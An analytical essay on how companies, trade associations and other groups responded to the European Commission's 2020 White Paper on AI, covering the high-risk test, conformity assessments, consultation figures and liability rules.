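# Company responses to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI

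## What did the Commission propose in 2020, and how did business answer compared with others?

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, published a White Paper on artificial intelligence (AI). A White Paper is a policy document in which the Commission sets out options before it drafts a law. This one first outlined what became the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in amended form in 2024. The Commission took comments on the White Paper until 14 June 2020. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, SAP, Siemens and many other companies and trade associations responded, as did universities, campaign groups, public authorities and private citizens. The strictness of the rules and the number of products they would cover mattered a great deal to the companies.

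### The high-risk test

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* begins by listing benefits of AI, such as more precise medical diagnosis and more efficient farming, and risks, such as opaque decision-making. The Commission wanted to encourage the benefits and contain the risks. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the draft law, called this a "twin objective". The White Paper therefore had one part on research money, skills and support for small firms, and another on regulation, which drew most of the argument.

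The White Paper's chapter on regulation, listed in the EU Monitor database as the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), begins with existing law. Rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer protection, product safety and liability already applied to developers (the companies that build AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them). But the Commission saw gaps. General safety law covered products but not services, and outside a few sectors it was unclear whether stand-alone software counted as a product. Safety law also focused mainly on risks present when a product went on sale, although a system that learns or receives updates can become dangerous later. Meanwhile, member states had begun to act on their own. Malta had a voluntary certification system, Denmark was testing a data ethics seal, and an expert commission in Germany had called for five levels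 of regulation, from none to a complete ban. A company selling across Europe might soon have faced different rules in each country.

The Commission's answer was risk-based regulation, meaning rules whose strictness depends on how much harm a use of AI could do. In the White Paper this came down to a single line. Applications above it were "high-risk" and would have to meet new binding requirements; applications below it would face only the law that already existed. To count as high-risk, an application had to meet two criteria at once:

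1. It is used in a sector where significant risks can be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples.
2. Within that sector, it is used in such a way that significant risks are likely to arise.

The second criterion excluded harmless uses within the listed sectors. The European Commission explained that healthcare might well be a listed sector, but a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduling system would not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation. Regulators could judge a use by whether it had legal consequences for people, whether it could injure or kill them or cause serious damage, and whether they could reasonably avoid its effects.

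Because an AI use had to meet every criterion to count as high-risk, a dangerous use in an unlisted sector would not have qualified. The Commission therefore proposed exceptions for uses that would be high-risk in any sector. It named two: AI in recruitment and other situations affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, such as identifying faces in a crowd by checking them against a database. It allowed for more, for instance in consumer protection.

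The White Paper left a good deal vague. A bank, for example, could not have told from the paper whether its AI systems would count as high-risk. Finance is not among the paper's examples of high-risk sectors, but one of its examples of human oversight for high-risk systems involves an AI system that rejects credit card applications.

### What high-risk status would have meant

The Commission proposed requirements of the following kinds for high-risk applications:

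- Training data should be broad enough to cover the relevant situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- Developers should keep records of how they chose the data and how they built and tested the system, and in some cases keep the data themselves.
- Deployers should receive clear information on what the system is for, how accurate it is and under what conditions it works. Separately, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious.
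- The system should be robust and accurate, give reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand attempts to manipulate it.
- A human being should oversee it. Depending on the case, that could mean approving each output before it takes effect, reviewing it afterwards, or having a stop button.
- Remote biometric identification would have to meet specific requirements of its own, and the Commission announced a wider public debate on whether any circumstances justified its use in public places.

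Each duty would go to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, so a developer would be responsible for the design and a deployer for what happened in use. Companies based outside the EU would also have to comply if they offered products or services there.

To check all this, the Commission wanted a prior conformity assessment, which tests whether a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale or into use. EU product law had relied on such checks for years. In a self-assessment, the company does the checking. In a third-party assessment, an independent body or an authority does it. A body that a member state has designated for the job is called a notified body. The difference matters a lot to companies because an outside examiner costs money, takes time and can refuse approval. The White Paper leaned towards outside examiners but didn't quite settle the point. The Commission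 wrote that notified bodies "could" carry out the assessments and that independent assessment would increase trust. The examiners might inspect algorithms and training data, and they might have to repeat the assessment if the system kept learning. A system that failed because of its data might need retraining inside the EU.

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that certifying one AI product by outside examination would cost an average of €16,800 to €23,000, roughly 10–14% of its development cost. They called the exercise tentative because nobody yet knew what the law would contain.

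The Commission suggested a voluntary label for AI applications that were not high-risk. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set, and advertise this with a quality mark. Once it used the label, the requirements would bind it.

### Who took part

The Commission opened the consultation when it published the White Paper, and later extended the deadline from 19 May to 14 June 2020. According to the consultation page for the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the online questionnaire had three parts: support for the development and uptake of AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. Many questions asked for a score from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a Canadian research group, gave a 5 to the Commission's plans for research and innovation and a 2 to its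 plans for promoting AI in the public sector. Respondents could also write comments and attach a position paper, a free-form document of any length arguing their case.

In its summary report of July 2020, the Commission counted 1,215 contributions. Business sent 352 of them (29%), with 222 from individual companies and the rest from associations. The Commission also received more than 450 position papers. Other sources give slightly different totals. A later academic study started from 1,216 contributions. The figure of "over 1,250" includes position papers sent without a questionnaire, as shown by the notice in *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) from AENEAS, a microelectronics industry association. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) gives this larger figure as "more than 1250 stakeholders".

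The percentages describe only the people and organisations who had heard of the consultation and cared enough to answer. They do not represent European business or the European public, because the respondents were not a drawn sample. Renda and colleagues also noticed that NGOs had partly coordinated their answers, so some responses were not independent of each other.

### What the survey found on regulation

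Of all respondents, 42% wanted a new regulatory framework for AI, 33% thought changes to existing law could be enough, and 3% considered current law sufficient. Possible breaches of fundamental rights were an important or very important concern for 90%, and discriminatory outcomes were for 87%. The European Commission later described respondents as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That is fair, since three quarters wanted some change in the law, but a new AI law did not have majority support.

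On a separate question, 42.5% of all respondents and 54.6% of business respondents agreed that new compulsory requirements should be limited to high-risk applications. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, took the business figure to mean that a slim majority of companies saw a need for new legislation on high-risk AI.

Business respondents were keener than others to keep the scope of any new duties narrow. Of these respondents, 54.6% agreed with a narrow scope, compared with about 38% of other respondents, assuming everybody answered the question. The 54.6% does not show that business wanted an AI law, because a company that wanted none could still agree that any such law should cover as little as possible. A "no" is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a campaign group that wanted duties for all AI or from a firm that wanted none. The business figure also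 includes trade associations, so it is not strictly a figure for companies.

Businesses, public authorities, academics and NGOs all agreed that there were gaps in the law or that new legislation was needed, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, citing the Commission's impact assessment. This is the closest available evidence on whether business wanted new law, but it doesn't separate those who wanted a new framework from those who would have been content with changes to existing law.

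### How far business differed from the rest

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, compared the questionnaire responses more carefully. They began with 1,216 responses and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. That left 505, of which 201 came from business. They kept foreign companies that reported an office in the EU. The Commission had counted 352 business contributions, so the exclusions seem to have removed around 150 of them, though adding the non-EU organisations back in hardly changed the results.

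The three political scientists then built two indices, each the plain average of six answers on the 1–5 scale. The index of concern covers the worries that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make compensation harder to get, or be inaccurate. The index of stringency covers the importance of mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, together with clear rules on liability and safety. Their statistical model gave these averages:

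| Respondents | Concern | Stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business respondents were less worried and less insistent on rules than every other group, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The differences were larger in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Business respondents still rated mandatory requirements highly, with an average score of 4.18, which is above "important".

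Tallberg and colleagues found that technology firms scored 4.06 on stringency and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that technology firms wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did. I would state this less firmly, because only about a quarter of the business respondents were in technology, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest real difference.

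The larger problem is that two companies can give a requirement the same importance score while disagreeing about everything that was in dispute. Both might rate human oversight a 5, though one wants it for every AI system on the market, verified by an outside examiner, while the other wants it only for surgical robots and would rather sign its own declaration. The problem is worse for "clear" liability rules, because a firm can rate clarity as very important and mean that the existing rules should stay as they are. The study is therefore good evidence that business attached less importance to these requirements than others did, but it doesn't show how many products business wanted them to cover or who it thought should do the checking.

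### What the position papers add

Renda and colleagues reviewed 408 of the position papers and noted up to three main arguments in each, so their counts are minimums. The most common complaint, in at least 74 papers, was that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement. Every type of respondent raised it, but they disagreed on how to fix the definition. Some found it too broad and others too narrow. Many thought two categories were too few, and at least six papers recommended the German five-level scale instead.

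Business differed from other groups on some points. At least 24 business respondents thought the working definition of AI was too broad and only five thought it too narrow, while academics and NGOs tended to think it too narrow. One of the 34 business papers that discussed remote biometric identification supported a ban in public spaces. Nearly half of the 19 papers in favour of a ban came from NGOs.

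The requirements themselves were less divisive. At least 31% of business papers broadly agreed with the Commission's approach, compared with 21% of papers from NGOs and 22% from academics. More than half of the NGOs and academics did not mention the requirements, so the gap does not mean that business was keener on regulation. The business figure is consistent with the fairly high scores that business gave in the questionnaire.

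Businesses also disagreed with one another. Most of the large companies that discussed the voluntary label liked it, while most of the associations that discussed it doubted it, because of the cost or because they did not expect it to work. In the questionnaire's comment boxes, both car makers and NGOs asked for independent external assessment. Lake (2026), in a master's thesis at Leiden University, also found that the disagreements in the consultation cut across industry, civil society and public bodies. Businesses were divided even on the Commission's list of sectors, though the numbers are very small. At least five associations and large companies wanted to drop the list and judge each use in its context, while two of the three small and medium-sized firms that addressed it wanted to keep it.

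## What did the companies say about risk-based rules?

Google, Microsoft and Facebook all accepted that some uses of AI call for stricter rules than others. The arguments were mostly about how many uses the Commission should treat as high-risk and what a company should have to do before putting a high-risk system on the market.

Google, Microsoft and Facebook each published a summary of their filing. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, presented its position in *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*. Casper Klynge, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, did so in *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, and Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, wrote *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* (2020). Journalists also quoted from Google's 45-page filing, which is blunter than Walker's post. The Microsoft and Facebook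 positions below come only from the summaries, and those companies' filings may also be blunter.

Searches found no responses to the White Paper from IBM, SAP or Siemens. The three firms may still have submitted responses, because the full feedback that the European Commission offered for download in July 2020 could not be accessed. IBM had published a proposal by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, on 21 January 2020, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*. That was four weeks before the White Paper appeared, so the proposal was not a response to it. IBM (2021) later commented on the draft AI Act.

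Much of the detail in this section comes from three trade associations. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) represents digital technology companies across Europe, and Bitkom (2020) represents more than 2,700 companies in Germany's digital economy. BSA, an association of software companies, filed its response on 12 June 2020, but its positions below come from its December 2020 paper, *AI for Europe*. A member firm may disagree with its association, so BSA's views aren't necessarily IBM's, even though Leclerc has chaired a BSA policy committee.

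### The definition of AI

The White Paper cited two existing definitions of AI, one from an earlier Commission policy paper and a longer one from the Commission's expert group on AI. Google thought the Commission was defining AI far too broadly. In a passage of the filing quoted by Rappler, a Philippine news site, the company wrote that the definition "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope", and it asked for a narrower one. Walker left this complaint out of the blog post, where he asked only for a "more carefully nuanced" definition of high-risk applications. Readers of the post alone would not have learned that Google wanted to narrow the law's overall scope as well as its high-risk category.

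Bitkom explained why companies were concerned about a broad definition of AI even if only high-risk uses carried duties. A firm would have to decide whether each data-driven product was AI and, if so, whether it was high-risk, and there was no agreed way to answer the first question. In a high-risk sector, a broad definition could also cover ordinary software that companies had sold for years.

The associations disagreed on how AI should be defined. Bitkom rejected both definitions and offered an edited version of the expert group's, in which a system learns how to act from experience or from its designers. DIGITALEUROPE, which sat on the expert group, backed the group's original wording. It also backed the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set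 by people. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales might qualify, so the OECD's wording would have done little to address Google's complaint. Clegg asked the Commission to define AI precisely but proposed no wording in his post.

### Which uses count as high-risk

Industry was closer to agreement on the Commission's test, under which a use normally had to fall within a listed sector and also be risky in itself to count as high-risk. BSA supported the test. DIGITALEUROPE called it broadly workable but wanted the particular use to count for more than the sector. It also pointed out that the second criterion was circular, because it in effect defined a use as high-risk if significant risks were likely to arise from it. The result therefore depended on how the risk was assessed, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted that assessment to weigh both how likely a harm was and how severe it would be.

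Bitkom called it reasonable to judge risk by both sector and use, because going by sector alone would cover too much and going by use alone would create too much bureaucracy. But it warned that a list of high-risk sectors would be very difficult to manage and could discourage harmless uses of AI in those sectors. Bitkom wanted the list dropped if the Commission couldn't find clear criteria for it.

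Several respondents asked the Commission to consider the risks of not using AI. Bitkom wanted regulators to compare each risk with the situation without AI. DIGITALEUROPE worried that regulators would demand far better performance from AI than from the people or older systems it replaced. Klynge argued that compliance costs shouldn't keep a product off the market when AI would make it safer. This is a good argument when the harms with and without AI can be measured on the same scale, such as the number of missed tumours. It is weaker for face recognition in a public square, where many people object to being identified at all and a more accurate system may worry them more.

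Facebook's Nick Clegg urged the Commission to avoid "broad undefined terms and exceptions" such as "immaterial damage" and "exceptional circumstances". DIGITALEUROPE also wanted immaterial damage removed from the definition of risk, because the term could cover anything from economic loss to emotional distress and would need a subjective judgement each time.

But the Commission had given examples of what it meant, which the Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* quotes: loss of privacy, limits on free expression, harm to human dignity, and discrimination, for instance in access to employment. Deleting the term would have weakened the test for the same harms that worried most respondents to the consultation. The test would still have covered some of them, since regulators could also consider whether a use had legal consequences for people. Facebook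 had an interest in the deletion because it used AI to rank posts and find hate speech, and the harms such systems can do are largely immaterial, though Clegg didn't make that connection himself.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Commission to limit the exceptions for uses such as recruitment to a closed set, with evidence and consultation before any addition and a transition period afterwards.

Klynge instead wanted the Commission to separate risks to safety from risks to fundamental rights, with different rules and compliance regimes for each. This has a practical basis, because an engineer can test whether a car brakes in time, but whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends on the law, the job and who applies. Microsoft's approach would have kept rights covered by the AI rules, whereas Facebook's edit risked excluding some of them. But Klynge's post doesn't specify what the rules on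 rights should require, so it is hard to tell how strict Microsoft wanted them to be.

### New law or existing law

Bitkom was the most sceptical of new legislation. It saw no need in principle for AI-specific regulation and no major gaps in EU law, and it wanted any new rules to sit within the law for each sector. It also challenged the Commission's premise that a lack of trust was holding AI back. Bitkom thought expected costs and legal uncertainty were more likely obstacles, though it gave no figures to support that. BSA wanted an in-depth study of existing law first, with new legislation only if nothing else could fill a gap.

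Google asked for modest additions to existing law. In the passages quoted from its filing, it wrote that many existing laws were already broad enough to apply to AI, that it was "worth evaluating" whether specific problems revealed gaps, and that the EU should fill any gaps with "practical, principles-based rules which build on existing legislation". Foo Yun Chee's report for Reuters implied a more absolute position, saying Google had called on the EU to use current laws "rather than draft new ones". Walker's post is consistent with the filing but much warmer in tone. He applauded the Commission's investment plans, appreciated its "proportionate, risk-based approach" and presented Google's objections as "a couple of suggestions".

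Of the three firms, Microsoft was the most open to new legal duties. Klynge wanted the EU to give companies incentives to adopt governance standards, such as requiring developers to be open about the limits and risks of their systems. If companies didn't do this voluntarily, he thought the law should require it, "at least for high-risk use cases". He also asked the Commission to rely on existing law as much as possible. His support for a legal requirement was a real concession, but it depended on somebody deciding that voluntary standards had failed, and he suggested no deadline or test for that.

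Clegg said Facebook wanted any new regulation to build on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In IBM's January paper, Hagemann and Leclerc called for "precision regulation", under which duties would increase with the risk of each use of AI. For bias testing, however, they preferred agreed definitions, best practices and global standards to "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements".

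### Who should do the checking

Facebook objected most directly to the Commission's plan for conformity assessments before a system went on the market. Clegg argued that prior checks by regulators or third-party auditors could overburden developers and hold back innovation. He preferred the GDPR's model, in which a company assesses the risks of what it does and the regulator acts if it assesses them badly or fails to reduce them. The company would still have legal duties, but no outsider would have to approve the system before people were exposed to it.

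Where regulators already review a product before it goes on sale, as they do with many medical devices, Google's Walker wanted the same review to cover the AI inside it. This would avoid duplicate work and probably be quicker. For the "(probably) rare" high-risk uses that existing regulation didn't obviously cover, he wanted companies to assess themselves and document the risks, following official guidance on due diligence. Further scrutiny could follow after launch. He pointed out that a check before launch has to rely on forecasts of how people will use the system.

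Google accepted outside review where it already existed but opposed adding a new layer of it. How much that would have left to self-assessment depends on whether cases without existing review were rare. Walker offered no evidence that they were, and the Commission's own exceptions suggest they were not. Recruitment software, for example, had no approval procedure comparable to the one for medical devices, and recruiters were common customers.

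DIGITALEUROPE wanted to use existing procedures too. It asked that any additional assessment be a self-assessment, limited to the highest-risk scenarios, where there was a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety. Read literally, this would have exempted a discriminatory hiring tool from the new assessments. To protect rights, DIGITALEUROPE relied mainly on companies' internal controls, which it thought the law should encourage without prescribing in detail. It also suggested a voluntary certificate for a company's development process, so that each new version of a product wouldn't need a fresh assessment.

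Frequent updates posed a problem for the Commission's plan. Bitkom noted that developers release new versions at short intervals, and it wanted clear rules on which changes would trigger another assessment. It feared that the assessments could become "massive bottlenecks". Although Bitkom doubted whether there should be a new law at all, it was milder on this issue than Facebook. It asked the Commission to consider self-regulation alongside mandatory assessments for high-risk uses and welcomed the plan to build on existing procedures.

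BSA recommended "impact assessments", in which developers and deployers would document the risks they had found and what they had done about them. IBM had proposed something similar in January, in a paper by Hagemann and Leclerc. Under its proposal, every company providing or owning an AI system would make a quick initial assessment, and high-risk uses would get a detailed one, which the company would have to document, keep for a minimum period and make auditable. Hagemann and Leclerc didn't specify who would do the auditing, so their paper can't be counted firmly as support for either self-assessment or third-party assessment. Klynge didn't choose between the two either.

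### Training data and record-keeping

Google told the Commission that mandatory requirements on training data would conflict with privacy and copyright law, according to Foo. It also said the requirements would slow the use of AI in emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and that regulators should work closely with AI practitioners instead. Walker left this objection out of the post as well. Clegg mentioned similar tensions with data protection and intellectual property law.

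Bitkom said that a developer may need personal data to check a system for discrimination, but that the GDPR often prevents it from collecting that data. A requirement to keep training data can also conflict with a person's right to have their data erased. Some developers have no complete data set to keep, because their systems learn from a continuous stream or use federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stays on separate devices or with separate organisations. Bitkom also thought that the requirement for reproducible results was sometimes impossible to meet, because a developer might have to recreate the entire flow of data behind a model.

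These problems were real, but not all of them counted against the Commission's plan. The plan required developers to keep the data sets themselves only in some cases. A clash between two EU laws is also a reason to adjust one of them, perhaps by allowing developers to use sensitive data for bias tests. IBM had argued in January that companies needed audit trails for their training data to explain decisions with significant effects on people. This fits poorly with Bitkom's view that such records were unlikely to yield anything meaningful.

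Bitkom preferred to judge a system by its results, arguing that discrimination occurs only when somebody uses the system. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the requirements to fit the risk. For example, a system that could disadvantage an ethnic group might have to reach set levels of accuracy for different groups, on both its training and test data. A system that predicts collisions on a production line would need quite different safeguards. BSA likewise opposed uniform requirements for data and records.

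### Developer or deployer

Klynge agreed with the Commission that duties should go to whoever was best placed to handle them, and wanted it to clarify which requirements applied to whom. BSA called the principle a "guiding light" and proposed applying it through the GDPR's distinction between a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under its proposal, the deployer would generally be the controller and the developer the processor.

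Under BSA's scheme, the developer of an AI tool for scoring loan applicants, for example, would describe what the tool could and couldn't do. A bank that bought the tool would typically assess its impact in context and tell applicants that it was using AI. BSA argued that the developer of a general-purpose system often can't know whether a customer is using it for something high-risk. That is true, but the scheme would also have suited BSA, an association of software companies, because it put much of the work on their customers. BSA also wanted businesses to be free to divide responsibilities by contract, which might have let a large vendor pass still more of them to a small customer.

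Bitkom found the Commission's principle "worrying". Citing the polluter-pays principle, it argued that the law should assign duties first to those most responsible for causing a risk, even if somebody else is better placed to reduce it. DIGITALEUROPE wanted both developers and deployers to carry out risk assessments. IBM's January paper had also proposed shared responsibility, under which both "providers" and "owners" would test for bias but owners would be responsible for complying with discrimination law. Neither Walker nor Clegg publicly addressed who should bear these duties.

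### The case for wider rules

Some respondents thought the Commission had already conceded too much by regulating only high-risk uses. In *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, Valenti and Beltrà (2020) argued on behalf of the Open Society European Policy Institute, the EU policy arm of a network of human rights funders. They said high-risk-only rules would leave out important uses and fail to deal with systems that moved from one sector to another. They wanted the law to cover every type of use that poses risks to people. They also wanted a separate regime for the public sector, with public registers of automated systems, and a ban on biometric identification in public places.

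Wahl (2020) reports in *Commission* that 30.6% of respondents were sceptical of limiting new requirements to high-risk applications. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, wanted mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments for all AI applications.

Cost is a serious objection to this. Many small products might not be viable at the price Renda and colleagues estimated for outside certification. Valenti and Beltrà wanted independent human rights impact assessments before systems entered the market, but didn't estimate their cost. Some of their other proposals, such as a public register, would cost much less than certification. Cost is therefore a strong argument against examining every AI system, but a fairly weak one against applying some requirements to all of them.

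The argument about duplication is convincing for cars and medical devices, which regulators already examine, but less so for policing, immigration and social welfare, where no product regulator routinely approves the software. These were the public functions that most worried Valenti and Beltrà. Applying the requirements to more AI applications also needn't duplicate checks. The Scottish Government thought the Commission's requirements were relevant to all AI applications, yet it agreed that conformity assessments for high-risk ones should be part of existing procedures.

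BSA unintentionally supports the worry about systems that move between sectors with its point about general-purpose systems. If a developer can't know how customers will use its product, it may treat the product as low-risk and keep few records of how it built it. When a deployer later uses the product to select job applicants, the information needed to check it may no longer exist. The companies could reply that the deployer should choose a better-documented product, but the deployer can do that only if such products are on sale.

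Like Facebook, Valenti and Beltrà wanted the EU to start by applying its existing laws, and they asked for ambitious enforcement of the GDPR. They disagreed with Facebook about who should judge compliance. In their view, providers should never assess themselves, especially if the rules covered only high-risk uses, because voluntary and self-regulatory schemes had proved ineffective in the digital economy. They gave no evidence for this in their brief questionnaire answer, and Clegg gave no evidence in his post that regulators would catch bad self-assessments in time. Catching them would be particularly hard in recruitment, where a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI system was involved.

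## What did the companies say about liability?

Liability law decides who pays when testing and human oversight fail to prevent harm. The European Commission covered it in a separate document, *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published on the same day as the White Paper. The Commission thought that existing liability law had worked well and could in principle cope with AI, but it worried that people harmed by AI would sometimes find it harder to get compensation than people harmed by older technology.

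### One accident, several claims

The main EU law was the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes producers pay for damage from defective products. This is a form of strict liability, because the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. National laws offer further claims, only some of which depend on fault.

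The European Commission used a car accident to show how these claims fit together. Suppose that a car hits a cyclist while AI software is steering it:

- Under fault liability, the cyclist claims against the driver and has to prove that the driver's carelessness caused the injury. This may fail, because it is unclear when relying on an AI system counts as careless.
- Under product liability, the cyclist claims against the producer. Carelessness no longer matters, but the cyclist has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the crash. The evidence may lie in an algorithm and data that only the producer can open.
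- Under strict liability in national law, the cyclist typically claims against the car's owner, without having to prove fault or a defect. The owner's compulsory insurance pays. If a defect caused the crash, the insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer.

The cyclist is fairly well protected, because the last claim works the same way whether a person or a program was steering. But if a delivery robot had caused the accident in a country with no strict liability for such robots, the cyclist would have had only the two harder claims.

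The Commission thought that the directive, like safety law, was unclear about stand-alone software and too focused on the moment of sale. Some software developers couldn't tell whether they were "producers". A producer could escape liability if the defect didn't exist when the product went into circulation, or if nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge of the time. These defences might succeed more often for products that learn or receive updates. A victim who had failed to install a safety update might also get less compensation.

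The Commission asked for views on several remedies. It could clarify what counts as a product and rethink the moment of "putting into circulation". It could also ease or reverse the burden of proof, so that in some cases the company would have to show that it was not responsible. For AI that exposes the public to serious danger, such as driverless vehicles and drones, it raised the possibility of strict liability with compulsory insurance. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission's AI White Paper* (2020), a law firm's commentary, predicted that changes to the burden of proof would be "highly controversial", but the firm found it difficult to see how else to share the risks fairly.

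### Google's case for the existing rules

In its May 2020 filing, Google urged the Commission to keep the current liability framework and be wary of expanding it, according to Foo. In a passage Rappler quoted, the company warned that a "dramatic and unprecedented expansion" would hold back innovation and "disproportionately hinder European SMEs" (small and medium-sized firms). Google didn't mention liability in its public blog post about the filing.

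Google set out its reasons more fully a year later in its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, which its *Policy perspectives* page dates to 28 July 2021. It argued that strict liability for software and AI would have a "profound chilling effect on innovation and digitization in Europe". It said developers can't remove every bug before release and, if strictly liable for any bug, might stop releasing almost all software in Europe. It also said that liability for updates would discourage developers from fixing old products, and that a single faulty line of code in millions of devices could lead to a claim from every user.

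The argument about bugs is overstated. Under the 1985 directive, a producer pays only for defects that cause physical or material damage, and most bugs cause neither. Google also wrote that strict liability is reserved around the world for "abnormally hazardous situations", but the directive already applied it to producers of ordinary goods, as Google acknowledged elsewhere in the same comments.

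Google was more convincing on the types of damage. It imagined a student who loses a term paper in a software crash, fails the class, and sues for an extra year of study and lost income. A court would struggle to decide how much of that loss the crash had caused. This is a reason to limit the losses a victim can claim, but it doesn't explain why a developer should escape strict liability when its software injures somebody.

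Google offered a compromise in which the law could treat software, such as medical software, as a "quasi-product" if people use it more like a product than a service and it could physically injure them or damage property. Google also accepted a change to the burden of proof where the properties of a particular AI system would make proof unreasonably difficult. Otherwise it wanted the Commission to wait to see how the AI Act worked, because the Act's rules on documentation and transparency might solve much of the problem. Those rules might help, but the proposed Act directed its information duties mainly at the organisations using AI systems, so the injured cyclist would still have needed a way to get the records.

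### What the trade associations wanted

DIGITALEUROPE saw "little to no gaps" in safety and liability law. It considered the directive's age a strength because the same rules had worked through decades of technological change. It was willing to clarify that software embedded in a product is part of that product, though it noted that courts had largely taken this view already. It wanted companies to remain free to divide responsibility by contract and opposed holding a technology provider liable for uses the contract excluded.

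DIGITALEUROPE called reversing the burden of proof "a very sharp tool". A producer may not know how the victim used the product, so it may be unable to prove that something else caused the harm. DIGITALEUROPE would have let courts require the producer to show that it had followed the applicable safety and AI rules in high-risk cases where proof would be an unreasonable hurdle for the victim. This concession was limited, because a producer can follow every rule and still sell a system that injures people, and the association didn't explain what the victim would receive in that case.

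DIGITALEUROPE accepted strict liability only in "very exceptional cases" where someone who has no contract with the company is killed or injured in a public space. That would cover a delivery robot that injures someone on the pavement, but not a care robot that injures its owner at home.

In its questionnaire response, *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) pointed to the long chain of firms behind many AI systems and argued that joint liability, under which several of them would answer for the same damage, "would not be workable". It thought nobody should be liable for problems "they had no awareness of or influence over". Google used the same words in its 2021 comments.

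CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, left liability out of the press release on its White Paper comments, CCIA (2020). Its position is clearer in CCIA (2021), a response to the Commission's later consultation on civil liability. It opposed defining stand-alone software and AI systems as products, and extending strict liability to updates or psychological harm. It also warned that reversing the burden of proof could invite "frivolous and fraudulent claims". BSA, the software association, took a similar position in a later submission on civil liability. It wrote that the Product Liability Directive had worked well for over 35 years, and asked the Commission to take more time so as not to "fix a problem that does not exist".

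Google is the only individual company whose position on liability is described here. Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, SAP, Siemens and Bitkom may also have taken positions.

### Support for changing the rules

Most respondents to the White Paper consultation disagreed with Google about the directive. Wahl reports that 60.7% favoured revising it to cover the risks of certain AI applications and 47% wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI applications.

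The questionnaire asked whether the Commission should amend the directive to "better cover" the risks of "certain AI applications". Respondents could have agreed whether they wanted only to clarify the status of embedded software or to rewrite the whole law. On national rules, they could also choose changes for specific AI applications only, so the 47% leaves out anyone who wanted a narrower reform. The figures aren't broken down by type of respondent, so they don't show how many businesses wanted change.

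The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) made one of the more radical proposals in its May 2020 position paper, asking the Commission to stop making liability depend on a "defect". It argued that the term suits products that leave the manufacturer's control once sold, whereas the developer of an AI product often stays connected to it, changes it through updates and may be the only one who understands it. vzbv therefore wanted developers and deployers to be liable for any damage their product causes when used as intended.

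vzbv also wanted to move the burden of proof to the companies that have the data. They would have to log whatever was needed to identify who was liable, and if the logs were missing, that would count against them. Its main example was a smart home with devices from several manufacturers. When something goes wrong, each manufacturer can blame the others, and the consumer may be unable to work out which device failed. vzbv's answer was joint liability for all the companies involved, which was exactly what AmCham EU considered unworkable.

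vzbv had the better of that dispute, at least in principle. Somebody has to bear the cost of finding out which device failed, and the companies know far more about their devices than the consumer does. They could compensate the consumer first and then divide the bill, much as a motor insurer pays a victim and then pursues the manufacturer. The arrangement would be harsh on a small supplier if its larger partners went bankrupt, but insurance could cover some of that risk.

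Dropping the defect requirement is harder to defend. Suppose a diagnostic system misses fewer tumours than the best doctors but still misses some. If a missed tumour counts as damage from the product, the developer would have to pay for each one, even though the system performed as well as anybody could expect. That might discourage companies from selling a product that saves lives. Shifting the burden of proof would deal with the consumer's lack of data without this effect.

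### What evidence did each side have?

The companies most often argued that nobody had shown a problem. Google had seen only "hypothetical challenges", CCIA knew of no real-world evidence that the rules prevented consumers from getting compensation, and DIGITALEUROPE asked for case studies before any reform. They had a point, since the Commission mostly described difficulties that could arise, and vzbv argued from examples such as the smart home, without data on actual claims.

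A lack of court cases is weak evidence that the law works. The European Commission feared that victims would give up because they couldn't afford experts or get access to the algorithm, which would also leave few cases to find. A survey of injured people, or of lawyers who had turned such claims away, would have been more informative, but neither the companies nor the Commission offered one.

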